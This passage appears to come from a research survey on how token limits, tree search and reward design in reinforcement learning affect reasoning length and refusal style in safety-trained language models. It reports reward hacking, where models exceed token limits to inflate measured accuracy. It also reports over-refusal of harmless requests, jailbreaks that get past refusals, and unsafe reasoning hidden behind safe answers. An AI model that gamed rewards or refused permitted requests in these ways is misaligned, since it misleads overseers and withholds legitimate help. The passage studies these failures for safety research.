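If cut-off responses score zero, training encourages the model to finish within the token limit and discourages it from running over. Keeping them only in the group average still encourages finishing, because finished responses still score well by comparison. Leaving them out altogether removes both pressures, since training then compares finished responses only with each other, without penalizing those that run over.

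Under this last treatment, finished responses became more accurate, but so many responses exceeded the token limit that total accuracy on the training problems fell. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking. When they later tested all three models with 32,000 tokens, enough to avoid most cut-offs, the models were equally accurate and differed only in response length. They therefore kept the zero score, which produced the shortest responses.

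*DAPO* reports a benefit from leaving cut-off responses out of the loss. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME, and adding this filter raised the result to 36%. The gradual length penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. The techniques were added one after another, so each gain might have been different in another order. *DAPO* allowed about 20,000 tokens and started from a base model with no training in long reasoning, while He and colleagues deliberately used a tight limit on a model that already reasoned at length.

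### Why a limit shortens some models and only bounds others

A limit has the most influence when many responses already exceed it. If the system cuts off 40% of responses, a model could raise its accuracy by up to two thirds by finishing every time, provided the newly finished answers were as accurate as the rest. If the system cuts off only 5%, the same change would raise accuracy by about 5%. In that case, solving more problems offers a larger gain, and if longer reasoning helps with that, responses can grow until they approach the limit.

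The Skywork experiments show both effects in one model. During the first training stage, with the 8,000-token limit, average response length on AIME fell from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens in tests that allowed 32,000, while accuracy stayed about the same. When He and colleagues raised the limit in later stages, length and accuracy both increased. The reward for a correct answer had not changed, but the model could now use longer reasoning to reach one.

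Another experiment compared a run that used a 16,000-token limit throughout with one that switched from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens after 540 steps. Both ended with an AIME accuracy of about 60%, so starting with the lower limit did no lasting harm. It also saved around 100 hours over 1,000 training steps.

This saving gives developers a reason to choose tight limits even if they don't particularly want short answers. For the largest Skywork model, generating rollouts took 223 of the 309 hours needed for 1,000 steps. Extra processors helped less and less because every update had to wait for the longest response. Producing 1,024 responses took 375 seconds on 32 processors and still took 205 seconds on 256.

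The limit in *DAPO* is closer to one that only bounds the response. Early in training, the model almost never checked its reasoning or backtracked. It later did both, and its responses generally grew longer, though their length sometimes levelled off or fell. The limit left room for this growth, so training could reinforce longer reasoning when it led to correct answers.

The code experiment by Jin and colleagues probably also shortened answers. Early in their other runs, the same starting model averaged about 7,300 tokens under a limit of 8,192, which suggests that the limit was cutting off many responses. GRPO training ended at between 5,300 and 5,800 tokens for every group size, so the limit may have affected length more than the number of rollouts did.

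To predict the effect of a token limit, a developer needs to know what share of responses exceed it at the start of training and how that share differs between kinds of prompts. The same 8,000-token limit can be tight for a model that has learned to reason at length but generous for one that has not.

### Tree search with a fixed number of tokens

The experiments above all use independent rollouts. He and colleagues note that earlier attempts to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning relied mainly on Monte Carlo tree search or on models that score individual steps. DeepSeek-R1 then showed that independent rollouts and a simple answer check could work well. Results on group size don't show how changing a simulation count or an exploration constant would affect a tree search, because a tree search distributes its tokens differently.

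A tree can save tokens by sharing the beginning of a response between several endings. If every complete response takes 8,000 tokens and the search may generate 64,000 in total, independent rollouts would give eight responses. A tree with one shared opening can produce more than eight if it branches later.

| Where the responses branch | Complete responses | Different openings |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 8 |
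| After 1,000 tokens | 9 | 1 |
| After 4,000 tokens | 15 | 1 |
| After 7,000 tokens | 57 | 1 |

For a mathematics problem, late branching can be useful if the opening is sound and most mistakes come near the end, because the 57 endings show in detail which final steps work. But if the opening contains the mistake, the search may use all 64,000 tokens on continuations that cannot succeed.

Late branching could be a bigger problem for refusals, because the first words may determine whether the model reasons about a request or simply declines. If 10% of openings lead to a reasoned reply, eight independent rollouts have a 57% chance of including at least one. Any tree in the table with a single opening has a 10% chance, however many endings it produces. A practical search would normally branch in several places, but the tokens it spends on more endings would still be unavailable for more openings.

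With a fixed token budget, raising the length limit for each response leaves fewer responses to compare. A tree search that stops when the budget runs out may also leave its longest branches unfinished. If those branches score zero, the search favours short reasoning for the same reason GRPO does, even though no response has reached its own length limit.

### What mathematics and code leave unknown about refusals

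When a model is trained on mathematics problems, a short response earns the reward only if it contains the right answer, so a model under pressure to be brief still has a reason to think. Safety training differs because a bare refusal of a dangerous request is short, always finishes and usually earns a good score.

In the phone example, bare refusals become the better choice once the system cuts off more than 25% of the reasoned replies. The training runs described above started well above that rate, at about 40% for He and colleagues and over 45% in Liu and colleagues' study of length-based rewards. Safety training may never reach such rates, because reasoning about a phone request would normally be much shorter than a competition solution. If it did, the same limits that shortened mathematical reasoning could remove the reasoning from refusals altogether.

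The content-moderation experiments come closer to this situation, since a model could earn the reward by giving the right label without a useful explanation. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. But their model classifies other people's content rather than deciding whether to help a user.

The mathematics results also don't show whether a length limit on one kind of task would change behaviour on another. Some spillover is plausible, because responses to easy problems became much shorter even though few had exceeded the limit. A developer who trains a model on mathematics and safety together could test this by changing the limit only for mathematics and measuring how long the model reasons before refusing.

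The recovery in the Skywork experiments may also not carry over. When He and colleagues raised the limit, the model still produced long, correct solutions that training could reinforce. The moderation study suggests that it matters whether the model can already produce such answers. On one task, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy from 0.72 to 0.82, and Liu and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to the model choosing good answers more often, rather than to a new ability to reason.

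If a tight token limit had made reasoned refusals rare, raising the limit might come too late to bring them back. Every reasoned refusal could now finish, but most groups of rollouts would not contain one.

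## Safety training with tree search: STAIR and later systems

A tree search might find rare refusals more easily than independent rollouts, because it samples alternatives at every step of a reply. Zhang and colleagues used tree search in STAIR to train models to reason about a request before refusing it. They argue that models trained on direct refusals mostly learn how to begin a refusal. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) can then succeed by getting the model past those first words.

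### How STAIR trains a model

Training begins with a warm-up, for which GPT-4o writes structured answers to just under 20,000 prompts, about half on safety and half ordinary requests. Each answer starts with an analysis of the problem, continues through titled reasoning steps and ends with a marked final answer. The model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2-7B, learns to copy this format, and the search later uses the markers to detect where each step ends.

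For each prompt, the search builds a tree in which every node is a reasoning step or a final answer. It selects nodes by UCB1, the rule without a prior, and samples four possible next steps whenever it expands a node. From one of them it continues to a final answer, which the model itself then grades. The model rates helpfulness from 1 to 5 and labels the answer safe or unsafe. After rescaling both grades to run from −1 to 1, the program combines safety (S) and helpfulness (H) into one reward:

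R = S · H + 2S

Zhang and colleagues wanted this reward to have three properties, which are easier to see when the formula is written as S · (H + 2):

- Any safe answer scores higher than any unsafe one. H + 2 is never below 1, so the reward always has the same sign as S.
- Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one, because detailed help with a harmful request does more damage.
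- If every answer is fully safe, the reward is H plus a constant, so the search behaves like an ordinary search for helpful answers. If every answer has the lowest helpfulness, the reward is simply S.

STAIR proves that, under some conditions on the reward's form, the last two properties restrict the reward to one family of functions. It uses the simplest member of that family that also has the first property. The 2 in S · H + 2S is necessary because with S · H + S, a useless safe answer and a useless unsafe one would both score zero.

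The table applies the reward to the phone request, with invented helpfulness ratings.

| Reply | S | Helpfulness rating | H | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Refusal with safe help | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Vague harmful answer | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Detailed harmful answer | −1 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

The program pairs steps that follow the same text and applies the two value thresholds described earlier. Zhang and colleagues adjust these thresholds to collect a certain amount of data. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-valued step in each pair, and the updated model runs the next search.

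This happens in three rounds, each with 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary prompts. At 200 passes per prompt, a round takes about 2 million rollouts.

### Results and ablations

StrongReject is a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o scores how willingly and capably a model helps with them. Zhang and colleagues report a goodness score, 1 minus GPT-4o's harm score, averaged over two kinds of jailbreak. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over GPT-4's on ordinary requests.

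| Stage | Goodness, Llama | Goodness, Qwen | AlpacaEval win rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 0.38 | 25.6% |
| After the warm-up | 0.65 | 0.74 | 31.2% |
| After round 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 34.5% |
| After round 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 36.2% |
| After round 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 38.7% |

The warm-up, which came before any tree search, accounts for 52% of Llama's total gain in goodness and 76% of Qwen's. By comparison, ordinary DPO on the full set of labelled data raised Llama's goodness only to 0.51 and lowered its AlpacaEval win rate to 15.3%.

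The later rounds differed from the first in their prompts as well as the quality of the search. Only rounds 2 and 3 included jailbreak prompts (1,000 and 2,000), which may partly explain why Llama's goodness rose faster in those rounds. An ablation gives better evidence that repeating the search helps. Using all the prompts in a single round produced a goodness of 0.73, compared with 0.88 when they were spread over three. Training three times as long on the first round's data produced only 0.67.

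Another ablation compared pairs of steps with pairs of complete replies from the same trees, using equal amounts of data. The step pairs gave a goodness of 0.70 and the reply pairs 0.67. Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data in the warm-up and found a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, though both stayed above the original model's level. None of these ablations changed the simulation count, the exploration constant, the number of children or the temperature.

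### What 200 passes can reach

STAIR's search makes 200 passes with an exploration constant of 1.5, four children per node and a sampling temperature of 1.2. The paper adds, "We adjust these parameters when higher diversity is needed", but gives no rule for doing so.

In a perfectly balanced tree, each pass visits one new node. The root and first three levels contain 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes, and the fourth level contains 256, so 200 passes would cover the first three levels and 115 nodes of the fourth. STAIR then runs one rollout from every node it has created but not visited, which would complete the fourth level. A real search favours promising branches, so it can go deeper. Following a single branch would take about four passes per level, so 200 passes could reach about 50 levels if the reply had that many steps.

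Four levels are probably enough for most refusals, since the three jailbreak examples in the paper contain one or two reasoning steps before the final answer. A balanced search would be a greater problem for longer reasoning, because steps beyond the fourth level would never become nodes and so could not enter a preference pair.

The balanced tree also bases the value of each of the 256 nodes on its fourth level, three quarters of the total, on a single rollout. One rollout is weak evidence for a reasoning step, which can lead to different answers on different attempts. This matters little for a final answer, because its text is already complete.

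The exploration constant does little to correct such errors. If a step's first rollout ends in a detailed harmful answer, its value is −3. After 200 visits to its parent, its selection score is −3 + 1.5 × √(ln 200), or 0.45. Any sibling that reliably leads to a bare refusal has a value of at least 1, so the search never returns to the low-scoring step, even if its reasoning was sound.

Even so, this search can favour longer reasoning without a reward for length. Suppose that answering a jailbreak immediately produces a bare refusal 60% of the time and a detailed harmful answer otherwise, while one more reasoning step raises the refusal rate to 90%. The expected reward is −0.6 for answering immediately and 0.6 for reasoning further. With one rollout for each option, more reasoning would win 36% of comparisons, answering immediately would win 6% and the rest would tie. For an obviously harmful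 request that the model always refuses, both options would earn the same reward and the search would produce no pair. Zhang and colleagues do not report how reasoning length changed during training.

### Which refusals the search can find

The reward favours refusals that also offer safe help, but the warm-up teaches the model to write short ones. The warm-up prompt tells GPT-4o to refuse unsafe requests concisely, gives one-line apologies as examples and warns against engaging further. Zhang and colleagues say they follow the common practice of commercial models, which is to refuse clearly in at most one sentence. They also replaced the longer refusals in one of their source datasets, though they used those replacements to train the comparison models.

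Suppose that after the warm-up, 5% of final answers to a harmful request combine refusal with safe help. A node with four answers as children then has about a 19% chance of including at least one such answer. If every reply has two reasoning steps before its answer, a full tree has 16 places where an answer can begin and 64 answers in total, which raises the chance of finding at least one helpful refusal to 96%. But if the first reasoning step determines the style, the tree has only four chances to find one, and the probability stays at 19%.

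Rollouts can also produce a helpful refusal, but the tree keeps only its reward. That reward can raise the value of the reasoning step the rollout started from, but the refusal's text cannot become the preferred answer in a pair.

Another of STAIR's sampling settings, top-p, could remove the style altogether. With top-p set to 0.9, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90% and discards the rest. Suppose one token decides between a bare refusal, at 95%, and a helpful one, at 5%. A temperature of 1.2 changes these probabilities to about 92% and 8%, so the program keeps only the token for the bare refusal. At a temperature of 1.4, the split would be 89% to 11%, the program would keep both tokens, and at least one of four children would have the helpful style 37% of the time. An unrecorded temperature adjustment for "higher diversity" could therefore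 decide whether the style appears in the training data at all. The effect would be less abrupt if the choice depended on several tokens.

The preference for helpful refusals also depends on how the model grades its own answers. If it rates a polite one-line refusal 5 as the correct response, a refusal that also offers safe help gains no advantage. Most pairs from harmful prompts would then compare a refusal with a compliant answer.

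The published examples suggest that the warm-up style persisted. After three rounds, the model refused all three jailbreaks in one or two sentences and offered no alternative help. Three examples can't establish how common that style was, and the safety benchmarks don't measure it. Zhang and colleagues tested only the harmful prompts in XSTest, not the harmless ones that sound harmful, so their result doesn't measure over-refusal. They also counted full and partial refusals together, so the result doesn't show refusal style either.

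### Whether a safety score should travel up the tree

STAIR passes each answer's safety score back to every step that led to it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *PRISM* that this can penalise a correct early analysis for a later mistake. Their system trains models that accept images as well as text, and every reply has four fixed stages: an analysis of the text, a description of the image, reasoning about both, and the answer.

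On harmful prompts, GPT-4o scores each stage for safety, and the score applies only to that stage. On harmless prompts, GPT-4o scores helpfulness against a reference answer, and the search passes this score back up the tree as usual. PRISM tested this choice on Qwen2-VL with two sets of attacks and a general ability test.

| Training | Attack success, JailbreakV subset | Attack success, MIS | General ability |
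|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 13.2% | 30.1% | 38.5 |
| Tree search, safety score passed back | 5.1% | 11.0% | 43.1 |
| Tree search, safety score kept at its stage | 0.4% | 6.0% | 48.9 |

This is good evidence that the way a search assigns credit can change what a model learns from the same kind of safety judgement. Unlike STAIR, PRISM does not let a reasoning step gain value by leading to a better refusal, so on harmful prompts its search cannot favour longer reasoning for the sake of the final answer. PRISM's fixed format also keeps the number of stages constant, although each stage can grow or shrink.

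PRISM explores three children per node, so its four levels below the root contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes. The limit of 200 passes is enough to build the entire tree, so a larger budget might improve the value estimates but would not reach new stages. The refusals include the kind of harm involved, such as a privacy concern, because the warm-up examples do.

Li and colleagues also re-implemented STAIR and trained it and PRISM on the same 1,000 examples. Attacks on the harder MIS questions succeeded 33% of the time against STAIR and 13% against PRISM. This comparison can't isolate the effect of how safety scores are treated, because PRISM also has a separate stage for describing the image. A comparison of four judge models is more informative about label noise. Any two of them ranked between 88.5% and 97.1% of preference pairs the same way, so changing the judge could reverse up to about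 one pair in nine.

### Searching for failures

*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to find unsafe behaviour instead of good refusals. It trains agents that look up documents over several steps, where a series of harmless-looking queries can add up to a harmful answer. A high value in the tree means the agent is moving towards such an answer. A separate language model scores the intermediate steps, which reduces the need for complete rollouts.

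When the search finds a failure, the original model receives the risky step with instructions to write a safe replacement. DPO trains the agent to prefer the replacement. For a final answer, the model is instructed to write a "Constructive Refusal", which politely declines and guides the user towards a related safe topic. The search determines which mistakes enter the data, so a larger simulation count could reveal more mistakes without making the preferred refusals any more varied, because the instructions largely determine what those refusals look like.

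To save computation, the program stops a rollout as soon as it detects standard refusal wording. This is reasonable when searching for failures, but a developer who reused the shortcut to search for good refusals would lose any help that came after that wording.

The trained agent also took fewer lookup steps. On one set of harmful requests, the average fell from 4.99 to 2.58, while training only on pairs of final answers reduced it to 3.77. Shen and colleagues regard fewer lookups as safer because the agent sees less harmful material. Safer answers can therefore come with a shorter process, although lookup steps are not the same as reasoning tokens.

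For models that handle images and text, *VisuoAlign* (Li, Zhao and Liu, 2025) searches over changes to the prompt, such as inserting a safety check. Its reward is a weighted sum of safety and task completion. Unlike STAIR's formula, a weighted sum can score an unsafe answer above a safe one if the unsafe answer completes the task well enough, depending on the weights.

Replacing the tree search with random sampling raised VisuoAlign's jailbreak success rate from 33% to 55%. The paper doesn't give the search budget for either method, so the tree search may have had more attempts. Its sensitivity tests vary settings used at answer time. For example, raising the risk threshold for refusal from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the jailbreak success rate to 50%, but this changed a filter on the finished model, not what the model had learned.

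### Published settings

| System | Search budget per prompt | Children per node | Depth limit | Exploration constant | Ablations related to the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR | 200 passes | 4 | None stated | 1.5 | Step pairs or full replies; number of rounds |
| PRISM | Up to 200 passes | 3 | 4 fixed stages | 1.5 | Safety score passed back or kept at its stage |
| VisuoAlign | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Tree search or random sampling |
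| COMPASS | 48 passes | Not given | 6 steps, then a forced answer | 1.8 | Random, standard or guided search; number of prompts |

Shen and colleagues did vary the maximum number of steps, but they measured only the accuracy of answers to factual questions. Their depth limit also differs from truncation because it forces an answer at step 6, so the judge can still score a long path.

The exploration constants are not directly comparable, because STAIR's rewards run from −3 to 3 and COMPASS's values run from 0 to 1. If two options differ by half of each system's scale and share 48 visits, the worse option gets about 11 visits with COMPASS's constant and one with STAIR's.

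Work outside safety shows that researchers can test or at least justify these choices. *DeepSearch* (2025), a system for training mathematical reasoning, derives its depth limit of 64 from a budget of 16,384 tokens and steps of 256 tokens. *Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) uses tree search to choose the order in which a language model fills in its answer. Raising the simulation count from 30 to 270 improved mathematics results by less than 2%, while broader exploration improved them by up to 13.6%. This search runs when the model answers, so the results don't show which setting matters more in training. Zhang and colleagues have released STAIR's code, data and models, so others could run a similar comparison on refusals.

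### The closest comparison with refusal style

One COMPASS ablation comes close to measuring how search affects refusal style. Shen and colleagues trained the same model on data from three kinds of search, with the same instructions for writing safe replacements and the same amount of training data. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply was harmful and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4, which gives a rough measure of refusal style. A bare refusal scores 1, an explanation of the risks 2, a refusal with a safe alternative 3, and detailed safe guidance 4.

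| Search used to make the data | Harmful replies, average | Safe-reply rating, RRB | Safe-reply rating, StrongReject | Safe-reply rating, WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 28.1% | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.17 |
| Standard tree search | 21.3% | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.34 |
| COMPASS's guided search | 18.0% | 2.63 | 2.57 | 2.26 |

Both tree searches produced higher ratings than random generation on all three sets of harmful requests, but the largest difference was only 0.24 points. Guided search did better than standard tree search on two sets and worse on the third. Shen and colleagues give no margin of error for these ratings. Each average covers only replies judged safe, so a model that starts refusing difficult requests is rated on a different mix of prompts.

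The number of training prompts had even less effect on the rating. Increasing it from 500 to 2,000 cut harmful replies on WildTeaming from 45.2% to 23.2%, while the rating fell slightly, from 2.37 to 2.26. On RRB, the rating went from 2.65 to 2.63. More search across more prompts made the agent refuse more reliably but did not make its refusals more helpful, as one would expect when the same instructions shape every preferred answer.

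## Safety training with sampled reasoning: when answers shrink to refusals

Safety training can also use independent rollouts, each with its own reasoning and answer. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used GRPO in this way to train a small model to think longer about unclear requests than about plainly harmful ones. In early runs, the model instead wrote less and less and began to refuse harmless requests.

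### How TARS trains a model

TARS, a system from Kim and colleagues, starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that does not normally reason before it answers. In a warm-up stage, the model learns to imitate about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1,000 harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues keep this training light, with a low learning rate and three passes over the data, because they want the model to learn to reason without settling on one way of doing it. The examples need not all be safe. After the warm-up, the model's reasoning is long and repetitive.

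The second stage runs GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with 8 rollouts per prompt and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The reward depends on the type of prompt:

- For a harmful prompt, a moderation tool scores the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. If the highest score is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the highest score.
- For a harmless prompt, a general reward model scores how well the answer does what the user asked. Half of these prompts are ordinary instructions, and half are harmless requests that sound harmful.
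- For both types, the reward is zero unless the rollout has markers around its reasoning in the right order.

The safety reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, and it gives most safe answers the same score. A bare apology, a refusal with useful advice and an irrelevant remark about cocktails can all receive 1. Under the format rule, a rollout that reaches the 4,096-token limit before closing its reasoning receives no reward, because it lacks the second marker.

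### Training on harmful prompts alone

Kim and colleagues first trained a model only on harmful prompts. The reward quickly approached its maximum, and response length fell sharply. When they asked this model how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions might help someone injure another player, and refused. A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts reasoned for longer and wrote a full guide, though some of its advice was poor, such as aiming for the top of the crossbar.

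The model trained only on harmful prompts had reverted to the shortest reasoning it had seen in the warm-up. When the warm-up data included examples with no reasoning, the model learned to skip reasoning and answered the football question with a one-line apology. The final version of TARS leaves out these examples. The warm-up affects how far reasoning can shrink because GRPO can only reinforce replies the model already produces.

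Once all eight rollouts in a group are safe refusals, every advantage is zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages reasoning. The fall in length must therefore begin earlier, while some rollouts still fail. Suppose half of the model's replies are short refusals, which are safe 99% of the time, and half contain long reasoning and are safe 90% of the time. About 36% of groups then contain an unsafe reply. In those groups the long replies do worse on average, so training shifts the model towards short ones. When only short refusals remain, every reply gets the same reward in 92% of groups, and the reward does not push the model back towards longer reasoning.

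Long replies that hit the token limit would add to this pressure. So would GRPO's division by length, if the training code keeps it.

Refusals also tend to be alike before this training begins. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares the replies of two safety-trained models to harmful and ordinary instructions. The most common opening accounted for over 20% of replies to harmful instructions and about 1% of replies to ordinary ones. A group of refusals may therefore offer little variety to select from, even if the reward scores better refusals higher.

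More rollouts would not solve the problem under this reward. A larger group helped in the phone example because the reasoned reply had a higher reward than the bare refusal, but under TARS's safety reward both score 1. A larger group would contain an unsafe reply more often, and the extra comparisons would favour the replies that are most reliably safe, which may well be the bluntest.

### What exploration does when every reply scores the same

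In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, where every reply in a group is unsafe. This happened in half of the groups of eight when they applied ordinary GRPO to reasoning models with harmful prompts. The advantages are zero here too, so the reward can't guide the model towards safety.

Two other forces may still act on the model. Many GRPO systems include a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, and some add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely. Chen and colleagues prove that, among replies with equal rewards, these two terms lead to

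new probability ∝ (reference probability)^α, where α = K / (K + H)

K is the weight of the KL penalty and H is the weight of the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, α is 1 and the model returns to the reference. Adding the bonus lowers α below 1 and makes rare replies more likely. In the groups that Chen and colleagues studied, this made the unsafe replies more varied.

The same formula applies to replies that are equally safe. If the reference model gives a bare refusal 90% of the time and a reasoned one 10%, equal weights for the two terms would raise the reasoned refusal's share to 25%. The shift could be larger in practice, because the formula applies to individual texts and reasoned refusals can be worded in many more ways. Stronger exploration might therefore preserve a refusal style that the reward neither favors nor penalizes. Chen and colleagues did not test this. In TARS, the KL penalty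 has a weight of only 0.001, so it would only weakly pull the model back towards the warm-up model's longer reasoning.

### Changing the prompts, the reward and the warm-up

Kim and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding harmless prompts. Refusals score badly on these prompts and useful answers score well, so groups still provide a signal. The researchers trained models on data containing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% harmful prompts. As the harmful share rose, the models resisted more attacks, refused more harmless requests and reasoned for less time.

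The total number of prompts stayed at 2,000, so each increase in harmless prompts also removed harmful ones, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. If the reported lengths are averages over all training prompts, part of the increase in length may also come from the higher share of harmless prompts, because answers to ordinary instructions tend to be longer than refusals.

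Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe. Using the general reward model for harmful prompts too, instead of the separate safety reward, gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusal, but over a narrower range. A developer who wanted a very cautious model could therefore get closer to one with the separate safety reward.

The warm-up experiment bears most directly on exploration. Kim and colleagues compared three warm-ups, then sampled eight answers to each harmless training prompt and scored them with the reward model.

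| Warm-up | Average score of the 8 answers | Best score of the 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest (learning rate 0.00001) | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| Light, used in TARS (0.00003) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| Heavy (0.0001, six passes) | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

After GRPO, the models that began with TARS's warm-up had the best trade-off between safety and refusal. The models that began with the heavy warm-up had a narrower range of trade-offs and refused more. Kim and colleagues attribute this to reduced diversity, which they measure by the best score of the eight.

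But the best score also rises when all the answers improve. The gap between the best and average scores measures variety more directly, and it is smallest for TARS's warm-up and largest for the heavy one. This measure is also imperfect, because scores can't exceed 1, so good answers have less room to vary. TARS's warm-up may have helped simply by giving GRPO better answers to start from. The lightest warm-up had the worst trade-off of the three, so less training is not always better.

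Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO without any reasoning, using the same reward and prompts. These models had a worse trade-off than TARS, which suggests that room to reason can help even when the reward is unchanged. This comparison is the closest the TARS experiments come to varying a length limit, but it also removed reasoning from the warm-up.

They also tested a larger search budget. For supervised training, they normally collected eight DeepSeek-R1 replies per prompt, but in one variant they sampled 16 and kept the best eight according to TARS's reward. The resulting models still did poorly against attacks. This selection is mild, since a style that appears in 10% of replies would make up at most about 20% of the selected data, so the result is weak evidence about best-of-64 or best-of-256.

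### Reasoning length by topic

Kim and colleagues used Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful or questionable requests sorted by topic, to test the model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Topic | Reasoning, tokens | Answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 |

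The model's reasoning was about 60% longer for unqualified advice than for hate speech. When a user asked for the meanest possible insult, it reasoned for 245 tokens and declined. It reasoned for 593 tokens about a request to remove a car's driver-assistance system, considering the law, the risks and whether the job might need a mechanic.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as the model adapting to ambiguity. But answer length varied much more than reasoning length, with the longest 3.7 times the shortest. The model may reason longer on advice questions partly because it is planning a long answer. The table covers only the finished model, so the differences may already have been present after the warm-up, before GRPO began.

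### SEAR: rewarding unsafe thoughts and safe answers

TARS leaves the content of the reasoning to the model. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that this gives the model too little reason to explore. In mathematics, a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. But when Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models, the reasoning rarely turned harmful, and when it did, the answer tended to become harmful too.

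Their system, SEAR, starts from TARS's warm-up model and also uses eight rollouts per prompt. On harmful prompts, it rewards harmful content in the reasoning and harmlessness in the answer. The reward for the reasoning is the highest harm score the moderation tool gives it, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus the answer's highest harm score. The model can then work through the harmful reading of a request before answering, which Kim and Kumar expect will help it recognise when a suspicious request is harmless.

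Their first version added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole rollout. Answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. They then skipped rollouts whose answers already had the highest safety score, and the reasoning became less harmful, because safe answers usually followed safe reasoning.

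The final version calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer. For example, rollout A might score 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.9 for its answer, while rollout B scores 0 and 1.

| Method | A's reasoning | A's answer | B's reasoning | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Separate rewards | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A single combined reward reinforces sample A's less safe answer because of the reasoning before it, while separate rewards reinforce A's exploration and sample B's safer answer. In training, separating the rewards kept the reasoning moderately harmful and the answers safe.

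Kim and Kumar compared models on resistance to two kinds of attack and on willingness to answer harmless requests that sound harmful. They scored each model by the quadratic mean of the two rates, which is the square root of the average of their squares. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for one combined reward and 0.892 for rewarding only a safe answer, as TARS does. A 7-billion-parameter version of TARS scored 0.909.

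The quadratic mean is a lenient measure of over-refusal. A model that refuses everything would still score 0.71, and one with rates of 100% and 80% would score higher than one with 90% on both. Kim and Kumar also averaged the weights of four training runs to make each final model, so the scores don't show how much individual runs differ.

A second test supports the claim that SEAR can recover from harmful reasoning. Kim and Kumar replaced the start of each model's reasoning with several harmful sentences and let the model continue. On one set of prompts, the answers scored 0.901 for safety with SEAR, 0.894 with one combined reward and 0.869 with the answer-only reward. Qwen3-1.7B, which had none of this training, scored 0.610. Training without the competing rewards therefore produced most of SEAR's advantage over Qwen3-1.7B.

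SEAR changes the reward to encourage exploration that a search setting might otherwise provide. This also trains the model to keep exploring when it is used. SEAR reinforces harmful reasoning by design, and that reasoning then appears in the finished model's output. KataGo, by contrast, removes surplus exploratory visits from its training target.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) treats unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer as a failure. Its method, SARA, rewards the model for recognising harmful intent early and for keeping its reasoning consistent with its answer. The paper counts reasoning as safe if, in at least one sentence, the model recognises the harm and uses that to refuse or change direction. SEAR's published example contains such a sentence, so the two approaches disagree less than they first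 appear to. But the example also includes plans to threaten a blackmail victim, which would be a problem for any developer who shows reasoning to users.

SEAR's rewards also treat refusal style unevenly. The instructions for one judge include a five-point scale that ranks a partial refusal with a safe alternative as milder than a plain refusal, and moralising as the most severe. But this judge scores only replies to harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, a bare apology and a refusal with safe help can earn the same reward, as they do in TARS.

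### Reasoning training without safety data

TARS's early runs had no harmless prompts. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case, where a model learns to reason from data with no safety examples. They tested s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and then gave it supervised safety training on one of two sets of 1,000 examples. SafeChain contains long reasoning. DirectRefusal, which they created, pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal.

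| Stage | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated them, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. When a model is trained to produce short, fixed thoughts on harmful questions, the habit seems to carry over partly to mathematics and science.

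Training on refusals can also make models refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller reasoning models on DirectRefusal and tested them on the harmless prompts in XSTest. Over-refusal rose from 0.4–1.2% to 32–50%. This training involved no search, so the form of the examples must have been enough to cause the increase.

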